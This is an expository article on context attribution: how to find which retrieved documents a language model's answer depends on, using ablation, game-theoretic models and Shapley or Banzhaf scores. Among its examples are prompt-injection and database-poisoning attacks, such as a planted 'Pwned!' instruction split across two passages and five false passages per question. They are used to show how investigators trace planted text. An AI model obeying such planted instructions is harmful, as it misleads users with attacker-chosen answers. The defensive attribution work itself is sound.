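# Which context documents a language model's output depends on: formal models and attribution methods

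## What does it mean for an output to depend on a document?

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a language model's input led the model to produce a particular output. Many systems built on language models answer questions using documents placed in the input with the question, such as search results, a company's files or a long contract. Only some of those documents affect the answer, and the answer alone rarely shows which ones. The most common way to find out is to remove documents, run the model again, and see whether and how the output changes.

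Knowing which documents an output depends on has several practical uses. A reader can check a claim against the passages behind it, and a developer can find the text that produced a wrong answer. Google's AI Overviews, a feature that writes answers above search results, once suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, which *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) attributes to a joke comment from Reddit in the model's context. Attackers also hide instructions in web pages or slip false passages into databases, and an investigator then has to find the planted text among everything else the model received. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) discusses another use, paying authors according to how much their work contributed to an output. That discussion is about training data, but a publisher whose article sits in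 a search assistant's context could ask to be paid on the same basis.

### From prompt to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes generating text by choosing a token from this distribution, appending it, computing a new distribution, and repeating. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and once it is appended, "Darwin" is likely to follow.

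The text that the model starts from is the prompt. Write Q for the question in it, C for the context (the documents supplied with the question) and R for the output, made of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_L. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(r_L | C, Q, r₁, …, r_{L−1})

C appears in every factor, so any document can in principle affect any token. Nothing in the formula records which document did.

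In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step retrieves documents from a collection and adds them to the context, and the model then generates an answer conditioned on them (Stanford lecture slides, 2026). This lets a model answer from private files or recent news, which its training data probably don't contain. The context can include many documents. In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues retrieved 50 texts for each question from collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million.

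To find which parts of the context affected an output, we first have to divide the context into units, called sources. A source may be a document, a passage, a sentence or even a word. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) works mainly with sentences, while Wang and colleagues cut long documents into 100-word passages. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) splits documents into 500-token passages for its test set, with neighbouring passages overlapping by 50 tokens.

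Part of the pattern of dependence that an experiment finds can come from where the text was divided into passages. If a fact falls where two neighbouring passages overlap, deleting either one alone leaves the fact in the context. When a boundary splits a sentence, the model may need both halves.

### Removing sources and measuring the effect

Context ablation means running the model again with some sources removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens of the removed sources, and mention replacing them with a placeholder as an alternative. Let n be the number of sources and U the subset that is kept. The value function v(U) measures how strongly the model favors the original output when only the sources in U are present. The original output is the one the model generated from the full context, and it stays fixed as U changes. v(∅) measures how strongly the model favors that output given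 the question alone.

A context with n sources has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten sources and more than a quadrillion for fifty. Nobody measures v on all of them in a context of realistic size, so much of the work on attribution is about choosing which few to measure.

The value function can use several scales. The strictest is exact match, where v(U) is 1 if the model, run on U, reproduces the original output and 0 otherwise. Another is the probability p(R | U, Q), which can be computed without generating new text by feeding the model the original output and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token. Also common are the logarithm of this probability and the logit, log(p/(1−p)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the logit when they fit a linear model to the results of random deletions, because bounded quantities are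 awkward regression targets.

Which source looks most important can depend on the scale. For example, three deletions might each lower the probability of the output by 0.09, but from different starting values. Logarithms here are natural.

| Probability before and after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.55 to 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
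| 0.10 to 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |

On the probability scale, the three are equal. On the log-probability scale, only the last stands out. On the logit scale, the first and last are equal and far larger than the middle one.

Exact match and probability can also give different results. If an output has 100 tokens and the model gives each of them probability 0.95, the whole output has a probability of about 0.006, yet a model that always picks its most likely token will write it every time. Exact match can also change when the answer doesn't. A deletion that turns "April 22, 2025" into "22 April 2025" takes exact match from 1 to 0. Some researchers therefore use looser measures. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. For models whose provider hides the probabilities, they instead use BLEU, which scores the overlap in wording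 between two texts. Trinh and colleagues check whether the answer is still correct.

One can also ask whether a single statement within a longer output depends on a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then use the probability of that statement given the context, the question and the preceding output. The preceding output stays fixed during the ablation, so if it already mentions a date that the statement repeats, the statement may remain probable after the source of the date is removed.

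Exact match also requires deterministic decoding. If a model samples its tokens at random, the same U may reproduce the original output on one run and not on the next, so "1 if the output is the same" has no single value. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, removes the randomness, so the output depends only on the prompt and v(U) only on U. Both Wang and colleagues and Trinh and colleagues decode greedily to make their results reproducible.

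Real servers do not always return the same output for the same prompt, even with greedy decoding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different texts among 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. The outputs vary because a server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. This shifts the sums slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller test of one prompt in five batch arrangements, in which one of the five outputs differed from token 58 onwards.

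In ablation, an experimenter who submits hundreds of reduced contexts in batches may blame a missing source for a change that the batching caused. This is mostly a problem for long outputs. All 1,000 Feynman texts agreed for their first 102 tokens, and short answers often end well before that. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts by using software that fixes the order of addition whatever the batch size. *MarginGate* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models on servers, have begun to offer deterministic modes.

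### Causing a statement and supporting it

A document can support an output without having influenced it. Worledge and colleagues introduced the terms the field now uses to distinguish these two relations. Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support a statement, whether or not the model used them, while contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce it. They defined contributive attribution for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source. An appendix extends the definition to the prompt using context ablation, which compares the output with what the model would have produced had the source not been in the context.

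A test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) is a forerunner of the corroborative idea. A statement s is attributable to a text P if an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P, s". In the paper's example, P is a paragraph saying that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, even though the hearer has to do a subtraction.

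Now suppose that a model with this paragraph in its context confuses the two dates and answers that *Wonderwall Music* came out in February 1943. Deleting the paragraph removes the wrong answer, so the paragraph caused the statement without supporting it. A search for supporting passages finds nothing, while a contributive method returns the paragraph, which a person debugging the answer needs to see. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give such misreadings as a reason to study contributive attribution in its own right.

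A document can also support an output without causing it, because models can answer from in-weight knowledge, which is information learned in training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often this knowledge accounts for an answer that cites a retrieved passage. They took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the context if it reported the false value, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that gave a clear result came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

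The exact rates deserve some caution because they vary with how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The failure of the usual safeguard is harder to dismiss. Automatic checkers that test whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the claims from memory apart from the rest.

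Support is a relation between two texts. As Worledge and colleagues point out, if a different model had produced the same statement, the same documents would corroborate it. Causation also depends on the particular model and everything it learned in training, so two models can give the same answer from the same context but depend on different parts of it.

### Necessary and sufficient sources

A source can still cause an output in more than one sense. Suppose we use the exact-match scale and the question alone does not produce the output, so v(∅) = 0. A source is necessary if removing only that source from the full context takes v from 1 to 0, and sufficient if v is 1 when that source is the whole context. We require v(∅) = 0 because a model that gives the output with no documents will probably also give it with any single irrelevant document, which it would be odd to call sufficient.

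Trinh and colleagues make the same correction in a graded version for groups of sources. They measure how much accuracy the full context adds over no context. A group's sufficiency is the share of that gain achieved with the group alone, and its necessity is the share lost when the group is removed. If a group has high sufficiency but low necessity, the remaining sources can supply the same information. If it has high necessity but low sufficiency, the gain also depends on other sources.

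Two examples from Wang and colleagues show these patterns clearly. In the height example, the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage reads "Alice is taller than Bob" and another reads "Bob is taller than Charlie". The model answers that Alice is taller than Charlie, which follows from the two passages together but from neither alone.

In the release-date example, the question is when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out, and the answer is April 22, 2025. Suppose two passages each state this date, so that either alone is enough for the model to give the answer. (In the original version, one of the two is a planted instruction to output the date, which can cause the answer but is not evidence for it.) In both examples, any other documents in the context are irrelevant. The idealised values of v are as follows.

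| Relevant passages present | v, height example | v, release-date example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One of the two, whichever it is | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The model needs all the height passages to answer correctly, so each is necessary but not sufficient. Either release-date passage is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. A researcher who removes only one source at a time will see the height answer fail while the release date stays the same, and may wrongly conclude that the model ignored both passages about *Andor*.

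The zeros in the top row are idealised. A model with no passages may well guess "Alice", since the question has only two possible answers. A model whose training data run past April 2025 may already know the *Andor* date, in which case removing both passages changes nothing, even though both state the right answer. Trinh and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the text of a source contributes and what the knowledge in it contributes. A score near zero can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew the information in it.

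With the idealisation in place, the set of responsible sources, T*, consists of the two relevant passages in both examples. Wang and colleagues model the height pattern as a unanimity game and the release-date pattern as an existence game. The two patterns respond differently to deletion, which a list of the members of T* doesn't show. Deleting either passage stops the model from concluding that Alice is taller than Charlie, but one has to find and delete both to stop it from giving the release date.

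## How are "all are required" and "any one suffices" modelled?

Wang and colleagues turn the height and release-date patterns into two definitions. Let N be the set of all n sources, and measure v on the exact-match scale. The output is a unanimity game if there is a non-empty set T* of sources such that, for every subset U of N,

v(U) = 1 if T* ⊆ U, and v(U) = 0 otherwise.

It is an existence game if there is a non-empty set T* such that, for every subset U of N,

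v(U) = 1 if U ∩ T* ≠ ∅, and v(U) = 0 otherwise.

In a unanimity game, the model gives the output exactly when all the sources in T* are present. In an existence game, it gives the output exactly when at least one of them is present. Sources outside T* make no difference in either game.

Both definitions are strong claims because they must hold for every subset of the sources. With ten sources, that means 1,024 contexts, and a single exception refutes the claim. If a definition does hold, v completely determines T*. In a unanimity game, T* contains each source whose removal from the full context stops the model from producing the output. In an existence game, T* contains each source that is enough on its own for the model to produce the output. The two definitions are equivalent when T* has only one member.

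Planted text can follow either pattern. Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which one passage states that Bob's favorite phrase is "Pwned!" and another tells the model to output Bob's favorite phrase. The attack needs both passages, so it is a unanimity game with m = 2. In their experiments on poisoned databases, they plant five false passages for each question, and any one passage can generally produce the wrong answer by itself. If the search step retrieves all five, the result is close to an existence game with m = 5, and an investigator who deletes four will still see the wrong answer.

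### Games and their duals

Both definitions come from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. A cooperative game assigns a number to every group, or coalition, of players, and 0 to the empty coalition. Wang and colleagues, who cite Roger Myerson's textbook *Game Theory*, treat each text as a player and the generation of the output as the players' joint decision.

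Unanimity games have a central place in the theory because they are the building blocks of all other games. As *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (2022) recounts, Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that any cooperative game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with only one possible choice of weights. Write u_S for the unanimity game in which S is the set of responsible sources. The release-date example, with passages T₁ and T₂, is then

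v = u_{T₁} + u_{T₂} − u_{T₁,T₂}

One passage alone gives 1 + 0 − 0 and both together give 1 + 1 − 1, so v is 1 either way. This decomposition is useful for studying attribution scores that are linear, meaning that the score for a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of the scores for each game. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that a linear score's values on the unanimity games determine its values on every game.

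Every game also has a dual, which *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games* (2025) defines by

v*(U) = v(N) − v(N∖U)

where N∖U is the full context without U. In context ablation, v*(U) is the loss from deleting U. The full context produced the output, so v(N) = 1 on the exact-match scale, and v*(U) is 1 exactly when deleting U destroys the output.

The dual of a unanimity game is an existence game with the same T*. Deleting U destroys the output when the remaining context no longer contains all of T*, which happens exactly when U includes at least one member of T*. Taking the dual twice gives back the original game, so the dual of an existence game is a unanimity game. *The topology of simple games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) mentions the American jury as a case that fits both descriptions, depending on which verdict counts as 1. If a conviction needs every juror's vote,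 convicting is a unanimity game and blocking a conviction is an existence game.

*The algebraic structures of social organizations* (2025) reports the game theorist Funaki's interpretation of the dual as the "optimistic" version of a game, because it gives what a coalition can get in the best situation for it. For documents, v(U) is what the sources in U achieve alone, and v*(U) is what they add when all the others are already present. The word "optimistic" suits sources that complement each other, such as the height passages, because a single passage achieves nothing alone but completes the answer when the other is present. It is misleading for sources that repeat each other, such as the release-date passages, because a single passage achieves everything alone but adds nothing when its duplicate is present.

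Testing T* only as a whole cannot distinguish the two games, because in both, T* alone yields the output and deleting all of T* destroys it. *DocAttriBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the regions of a page image that support an answer, includes two such tests, run on 1,600 examples with two models. The experimenters first masked everything except the marked evidence, then masked only the evidence, and measured how likely the answer remained each time. They concluded that the marked regions were both sufficient and necessary. That result could hold whether the model needs every line of a region or the region gives the answer twice. Distinguishing these cases requires masking parts of the region separately.

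### Minimal sufficient sets and minimal breaking sets

Both games are monotone yes-or-no functions. A yes-or-no function v is monotone if adding sources never changes its value from 1 to 0, so v(U) = 1 implies v(V) = 1 whenever V contains U. Game theorists call such functions simple games, and Valentiner and Volić trace the idea to work by Shapley in 1962, with a narrower definition dating from 1944.

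We can describe a monotone function v by its minimal sufficient sets instead of listing its value on all 2ⁿ subsets. A minimal sufficient set is a set of sources that yields the output on its own but no longer does so if we drop any member. These sets determine v because v(U) is 1 exactly when U contains at least one of them. A minimal breaking set is a set of sources whose removal from the full context destroys the output, while removing only part of the set does not. The minimal breaking sets of a game are the minimal sufficient sets of its dual. Here are both kinds of set for four ways in which an output can depend on three sources.

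| Dependence | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal breaking sets |
|---|---|---|
| All three (unanimity game) | {T₁, T₂, T₃} | {T₁}, {T₂}, {T₃} |
| Any one (existence game) | {T₁}, {T₂}, {T₃} | {T₁, T₂, T₃} |
| Any two | {T₁, T₂}, {T₁, T₃}, {T₂, T₃} | {T₁, T₂}, {T₁, T₃}, {T₂, T₃} |
| T₁ and (T₂ or T₃) | {T₁, T₂}, {T₁, T₃} | {T₁}, {T₂, T₃} |

A unanimity game on m documents has one minimal sufficient set, which contains all m documents, and m minimal breaking sets of one document each. An existence game on m documents has m minimal sufficient sets of one document each and one minimal breaking set, which contains all m.

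In every row, the minimal sufficient sets determine the minimal breaking sets, and vice versa. Deleting a set D of sources destroys the output exactly when D contains at least one source from every minimal sufficient set, because the output survives if any of those sets remains intact. A set that contains at least one member of every set in a family is called a hitting set of that family. The minimal breaking sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets and, by duality, the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal breaking sets.

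In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the corresponding result for machine-learning classifiers. An abductive explanation of a prediction is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that one can change to get a different prediction. The explanations of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations of the other kind. The proof builds on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems by finding minimal sets of components whose failure would explain the fault.

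Their running example is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "skips" for anything long, and also for short follow-ups by unknown authors. It predicts "reads" for a short, new item by a known author. Being short and new guarantees this prediction, and so does being short and by a known author. (The paper lists only the first combination, but the second follows from the same tree.) The prediction changes if the item is made long, or if it is made both a follow-up and by an unknown author. This is the pattern in the last row of the table, with "short" in place of T₁.

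*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also shows that an input appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one. When the output depends monotonically on the documents, the documents that appear in at least one minimal sufficient set are therefore the same as those that appear in at least one minimal breaking set. In the unanimity and existence games, these documents form the set T*.

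### Between the two games

Some outputs require more than one source but not all of them. Suppose a prompt tells the model to report a date only if at least two passages agree on it, and three passages state the date. The output then needs any two of the three. More generally, an output may need any k of the m sources in T*. This is the unanimity game when k = m and the existence game when k = 1. The minimal sufficient sets are the groups of k sources from T*. A breaking set must leave at most k − 1 of the m sources, so the minimal ones have m − k + 1 members. In the two-of-three example, the minimal breaking sets also have two members, so the game is its own dual.

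Some answers depend on a mix of "and" and "or". Suppose that T₁ and T₂ together show that Alice is taller than Charlie by comparing both with Bob, while T₃ and T₄ together show it by comparing both with Dana. The answer then needs (T₁ and T₂) or (T₃ and T₄), and breaking it takes one deletion from each pair. If instead T₁ and T₂ each state that Alice is taller than Bob, and T₃ and T₄ each state that Bob is taller than Charlie, the answer needs (T₁ or T₂) and (T₃ or T₄), which is the dual form. In both cases, all four passages matter, but none is necessary or sufficient by itself.

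In the unanimity, existence and k-of-m games, we can give each member of T* a weight of 1 and every other source 0, and the output appears when the total reaches a quota of m, 1 or k respectively. Valentiner and Volić show that no weights w₁ to w₄ and quota q work for the mixed form (T₁ and T₂) or (T₃ and T₄). Since {T₁, T₂} and {T₃, T₄} each yield the output, w₁ + w₂ ≥ q and w₃ + w₄ ≥ q, so the four weights add up to at least 2q. But {T₁, T₃} and {T₂, T₄} do not yield it, so w₁ + w₃ < q and w₂ + w₄ < q, and the four weights add up to less than 2q, which is a contradiction. One importance score per document therefore cannot describe this dependence, whatever the cut-off on the total.

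Mixed forms also occur where people expect a plain unanimity game. Each question in the HotpotQA dataset comes with two passages marked as necessary and others marked as irrelevant. One question is whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed earlier, and the two necessary passages give their founding years, 1981 and 1996. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the "irrelevant" passages give release dates before 1996 for Beastie Boys songs. Any one of these, together with the Shins passage, is enough to infer the answer. The answer therefore requires the Shins passage and at least one passage from a group made up of the Beastie Boys passage and the song passages.

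With four sources, the two types of game cover 26 of the 166 non-constant monotone functions. Four sources have 16 subsets, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 yes-or-no functions, of which 168 are monotone, including two constant ones. The 15 non-empty choices of T* give 15 unanimity games and 15 existence games, but the four games with a single responsible source appear in both lists, leaving 15 + 15 − 4 = 26. The following table breaks down both totals by the number of sources that make any difference. Each product is the number of ways to choose those sources times the number of functions for each choice.

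| Sources that matter | Non-constant monotone functions | Unanimity or existence games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| 2 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| 3 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| 4 | 1 × 114 = 114 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Total | 166 | 26 |

When only one or two sources matter, the two games cover every case. When three matter, they cover two of nine cases. The other seven are "any two of three", three versions of "T₁ and (T₂ or T₃)", and three of "T₁ or (T₂ and T₃)". With six sources in the context, the two games account for only 120 of 7,828,352 functions. These counts don't measure how often each structure occurs in practice, and questions that depend on one or two documents may be by far the most common.

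### Prior knowledge, suppression and order

Because T* is non-empty, v(∅) = 0 in both games, so neither covers an output that the model gives without context, such as an *Andor* date it already knows. For such an output, v(∅) = 1, and if dependence is monotone, v is 1 on every subset and there is no breaking set. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this by calculating the probability of the output without context. If it is high, the model's own knowledge is part of the explanation, and an investigator may need to look at the training data.

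Partial knowledge is harder to notice. Rorseth and colleagues give the example of a question about which chemical element is named after the physicist who developed the theory of relativity. In principle, answering it takes two passages, one identifying Einstein and another about einsteinium. If a model has already learned who developed relativity but not the name of the element, v(∅) is still 0, but T* contains only the passage about the element. The output still fits the definition, with m = 1 instead of 2.

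The definitions also rule out sources that suppress the output. Suppose T₁ gives the release date, T₂ reports a delay, and T₃ says the reported delay was false. A model might give the original date from T₁ alone, stop giving it when T₂ is added, and give it again when T₃ is added too. The function goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, so it is not monotone and neither game can describe it.

Hitting-set duality fails here as well. Suppose the model never gives the date without T₁. Then {T₁} is the only minimal sufficient set, but deleting T₃ alone also makes the model stop giving the date, so {T₃} is a minimal breaking set that does not contain T₁. The result for classifiers does not have this problem because Ignatiev and colleagues require a sufficient set to work whatever the other inputs are. {T₁} is not sufficient by that stricter standard, since the model no longer gives the date when T₂ is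 added. The smallest set that works whatever else is present is {T₁, T₃}, and the minimal breaking sets are {T₁} and {T₃}, as duality requires.

Neither definition takes the order of the sources into account. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration in which a user asks who is the best tennis player among Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, with several rankings in the context. The model answered Federer, and every combination of documents that produced this answer included a ranking by match wins. Moving that document from first to second place in the context changed the answer to Djokovic. A set T* found for one order may therefore not hold for another. Deleting a document also moves the later ones forward, so part of the deletion's effect may come from the change in position.

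### Counterfactuals, rules and demonstration sets

RAGE, the tool in that demonstration, searches directly for minimal sets. Its top-down search removes combinations of sources from the full context until the answer changes, which gives a breaking set. Its bottom-up search starts with no sources and adds combinations until the target answer appears, which gives a sufficient set. Both searches try smaller combinations first. Among combinations of the same size, they start with those whose sources are most relevant according to the model's attention or the search engine's scores.

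The search direction can greatly affect how many combinations must be tested. In another of the tool's examples, ten documents each name the tennis Player of the Year for one year from 2010 to 2019, and the user asks how often Djokovic won. The model answers five, and the tool returns the five documents for the years Djokovic won. If the model needs all five, a bottom-up search has to try all 385 combinations of one to four documents before reaching any combination of five. A top-down search finds a breaking set in at most six attempts, since only five of the ten documents are safe to delete. However, it stops after finding one required document, so the user would have to test the other documents to find all five.

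In their later work on rules, Rorseth and colleagues look for every minimal set instead of stopping at one. A retention rule for a set S holds if the output meets a user-chosen condition in every context that contains all of S, and an omission rule holds if it does so in every context that contains none of S. The condition can be much looser than exact match. In one example, a medical chatbot underrates pulmonary rehabilitation as a treatment for Long COVID. The condition is that its answer contradicts the clinical evidence, and a second model judges whether it does. The search finds one minimal retention rule, for documents D2 and D4 together, and none for either alone. The pattern is the same as in the height example, except that here the answer is bad.

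Suppose the retention condition is that the output appears and the omission condition is that it does not. If dependence is monotone, the minimal retention rules are the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal omission rules are the minimal breaking sets. In the delayed release example, which is not monotone, the minimal retention rule is {T₁, T₃} but the minimal omission rule is {T₁}. When the two kinds of rule involve different sources, as here, some source must be suppressing the output.

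The vocabulary varies between fields. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) divides counterfactual explanations into necessary reasons and sufficient reasons, where "sufficient" means sufficient to change the decision, not to produce it. A necessary reason is the part of the input that would have to change, while a sufficient reason is a set of new values that would change the decision. Context ablation can only keep or delete each document, so for a single output both kinds of reason amount to a set of documents whose deletion changes that output.

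*Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines similar ideas for demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the prompt to show the model how to do a task. It calls a demonstration sufficient for a question if adding it corrects a wrong answer, and necessary if removing it from the current context makes a right answer wrong. A set of demonstrations is sufficient if it makes the model answer every question in a group correctly, and necessary if removing any single demonstration makes at least one of those answers wrong. If we let v(U) be 1 when the model answers every question in the group correctly, a set with both properties is a minimal sufficient set. Necessity here is relative to the chosen set, so a necessary demonstration may still have an equally good substitute elsewhere in the training data.

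A training set has too many subsets to search them all, so Jin and colleagues compare demonstrations in pairs. If one is enough for the model to answer the other correctly, they drop the other, and if neither is enough, they keep both. This removes more than 20% of the data with similar performance. To guarantee that the remaining set is still sufficient, they assume that sufficiency is transitive, meaning that if A is sufficient for B and B for C, then A is sufficient for C.

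### The cost of finding minimal sets

If dependence is monotone, finding one minimal sufficient set takes only n runs of the model, one per source. The procedure starts from the full context and removes each source in turn, putting it back only if the model no longer produces the output. The set it finds depends on the order of removal. For the release date, it returns one of the two passages without indicating that the other exists.

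Monotonicity also makes it possible to check a proposed T* in m + 1 runs, because those runs determine the result for every other subset. For a unanimity game, they must show that T* alone yields the output and that deleting any one of its members from the full context prevents it. For an existence game, they must show that each member of T* yields the output alone and that deleting all of T* from the full context prevents it. Without monotonicity, all 2ⁿ subsets would have to be tested.

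Finding every minimal set is much harder, partly because there can be so many. If an output needs any 25 of 50 sources, it has about 126 trillion minimal sufficient sets, which is too many to list. Finding the smallest set is also hard in the worst case. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all inputs, but that modern solvers can often do it in practice. It also reports that finding contrastive examples first and computing a hitting set from them is often faster than searching for a smallest explanation directly.

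Rorseth and colleagues counted the model runs needed for an exhaustive search on 50 HotpotQA questions with GPT-5 Mini. Their algorithm starts from the full context and works down to smaller sets. A retention rule for S also requires the output to meet the condition in every larger context containing S, so once a set fails, the algorithm can skip all its subsets. With ten sources, finding all the retention rules took about 500 runs per question and finding all the omission rules about 250, compared with 1,024 for testing every subset. In a simulation where the answer depended perfectly on two passages, omission rules took more runs than retention rules. The order was reversed with GPT-5 Mini, partly because it often answered correctly without the passages it was supposed to need. The researchers treat ten sources as the practical limit.

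For larger contexts, they propose joining sources into groups, finding rules for the groups, discarding the groups that appear in no minimal rule, and splitting the rest. In a scenario with 50 planted documents, of which only two in combination trigger an attack, this takes at most 78 runs. The number of runs depends on how many groups remain after each round. If two remain, splitting them gives four groups and at most 16 subsets to test in the next round. If five remain, there can be up to 1,024 subsets, and if ten remain, more than a million.

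## What do single-document scores report in each case?

Because finding every minimal set takes so many runs, most attribution methods instead give each source a single number. Four of these numbers recur in the literature: the leave-one-out score, the single-text score, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. All of them start from marginal contributions. The marginal contribution of source i to a set U that does not contain it is the change in v when i joins the set:

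v(U ∪ {i}) − v(U)

### Definitions of the four scores

The leave-one-out score is the fall in v when we delete one source from the full context:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

This is the marginal contribution of i to the set of all the other sources. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) calls it a well-studied setting that matters in practice and develops an algorithm to estimate it.

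The single-text score uses a context with only one source in it:

STC(i) = v({i})

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which puts many deletion-based methods into one framework, gives a version of the score that subtracts v(∅). The two versions agree in the unanimity and existence games, where v(∅) = 0. When the model already knows the answer, only the version with the subtraction gives an irrelevant document a score of zero.

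For the Shapley value, imagine adding the sources to an empty context one at a time in random order, and noting how much v rises when i arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all n! orders:

φ(i) = Σ [|U|! (n − |U| − 1)! / n!] × [v(U ∪ {i}) − v(U)]

The sum runs over all sets U that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the sources in U come before i.

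The Banzhaf value averages over the same sets but weights them all equally:

β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(U ∪ {i}) − v(U)]

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, compares such scores by how much weight they give to sets of each size. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the set of size n − 1, while the single-text score puts all its weight on size 0. The Shapley value gives each size from 0 to n − 1 the same total weight, 1/n. The Banzhaf value gives the most weight to middle sizes, because most subsets are of middle size. With 50 sources, about 95% of its weight falls on sets that contain between 18 and 31 of the other 49, compared with 28% for the Shapley value.

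The scores also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs of the model and the single-text score takes n, but exact Shapley and Banzhaf values need v on all 2ⁿ subsets. That is manageable for a few sources. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) computes exact Banzhaf values for four prompt fields, which takes 16 contexts. For larger sets of retrieved documents, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, estimate Shapley values from at most ten contexts per document. Wang and colleagues average over a few random orders.

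### Scores in the unanimity and existence games

Let i be a member of T*, and let m be at least 2. In a unanimity game, the marginal contribution of i to U is 1 if U contains the other m − 1 members of T*, and 0 otherwise. The four scores follow from these marginal contributions.

The leave-one-out score is 1, because the full context contains all the other members of T*. The single-text score is 0, because an empty context contains none of them. In a random order, i raises v only if it arrives last among the m members of T*, so its Shapley value is 1/m. The Banzhaf value is the fraction of sets U that contain the other m − 1 members. Each of the remaining n − m sources can be in or out, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets contain them, and the value is 1/2ᵐ⁻¹. *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (Ryzák and Kroupa, 2026) proves the Banzhaf formula with the same count.

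In an existence game, i contributes 1 if U contains none of the other members of T*. Leave-one-out now gives 0 and the single-text score gives 1. The Shapley value is still 1/m, because that is the probability that i comes first, instead of last, among the members of T* in a random order. The Banzhaf value is also unchanged, because the number of sets that contain none of the other m − 1 members is again 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

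| Score for a member of T* | Game | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Unanimity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | Existence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-text | Unanimity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-text | Existence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | Either | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Banzhaf | Either | 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 |

Sources outside T* score 0 in every case. The total number of sources n does not appear in the table, so adding irrelevant documents does not change these scores. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) calls this property Null Player Out and notes that all the standard values have it.

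Estimates from a few random orders can still miss members of T*, because in either game exactly one member gets credit in each order. With m = 5, a given member has a (4/5)⁵ ≈ 33% chance of getting no credit in five orders and an 11% chance in ten. Wang and colleagues used five and ten orders when they compared the Shapley value with other methods, though they measured v as a probability, which can also register partial effects.

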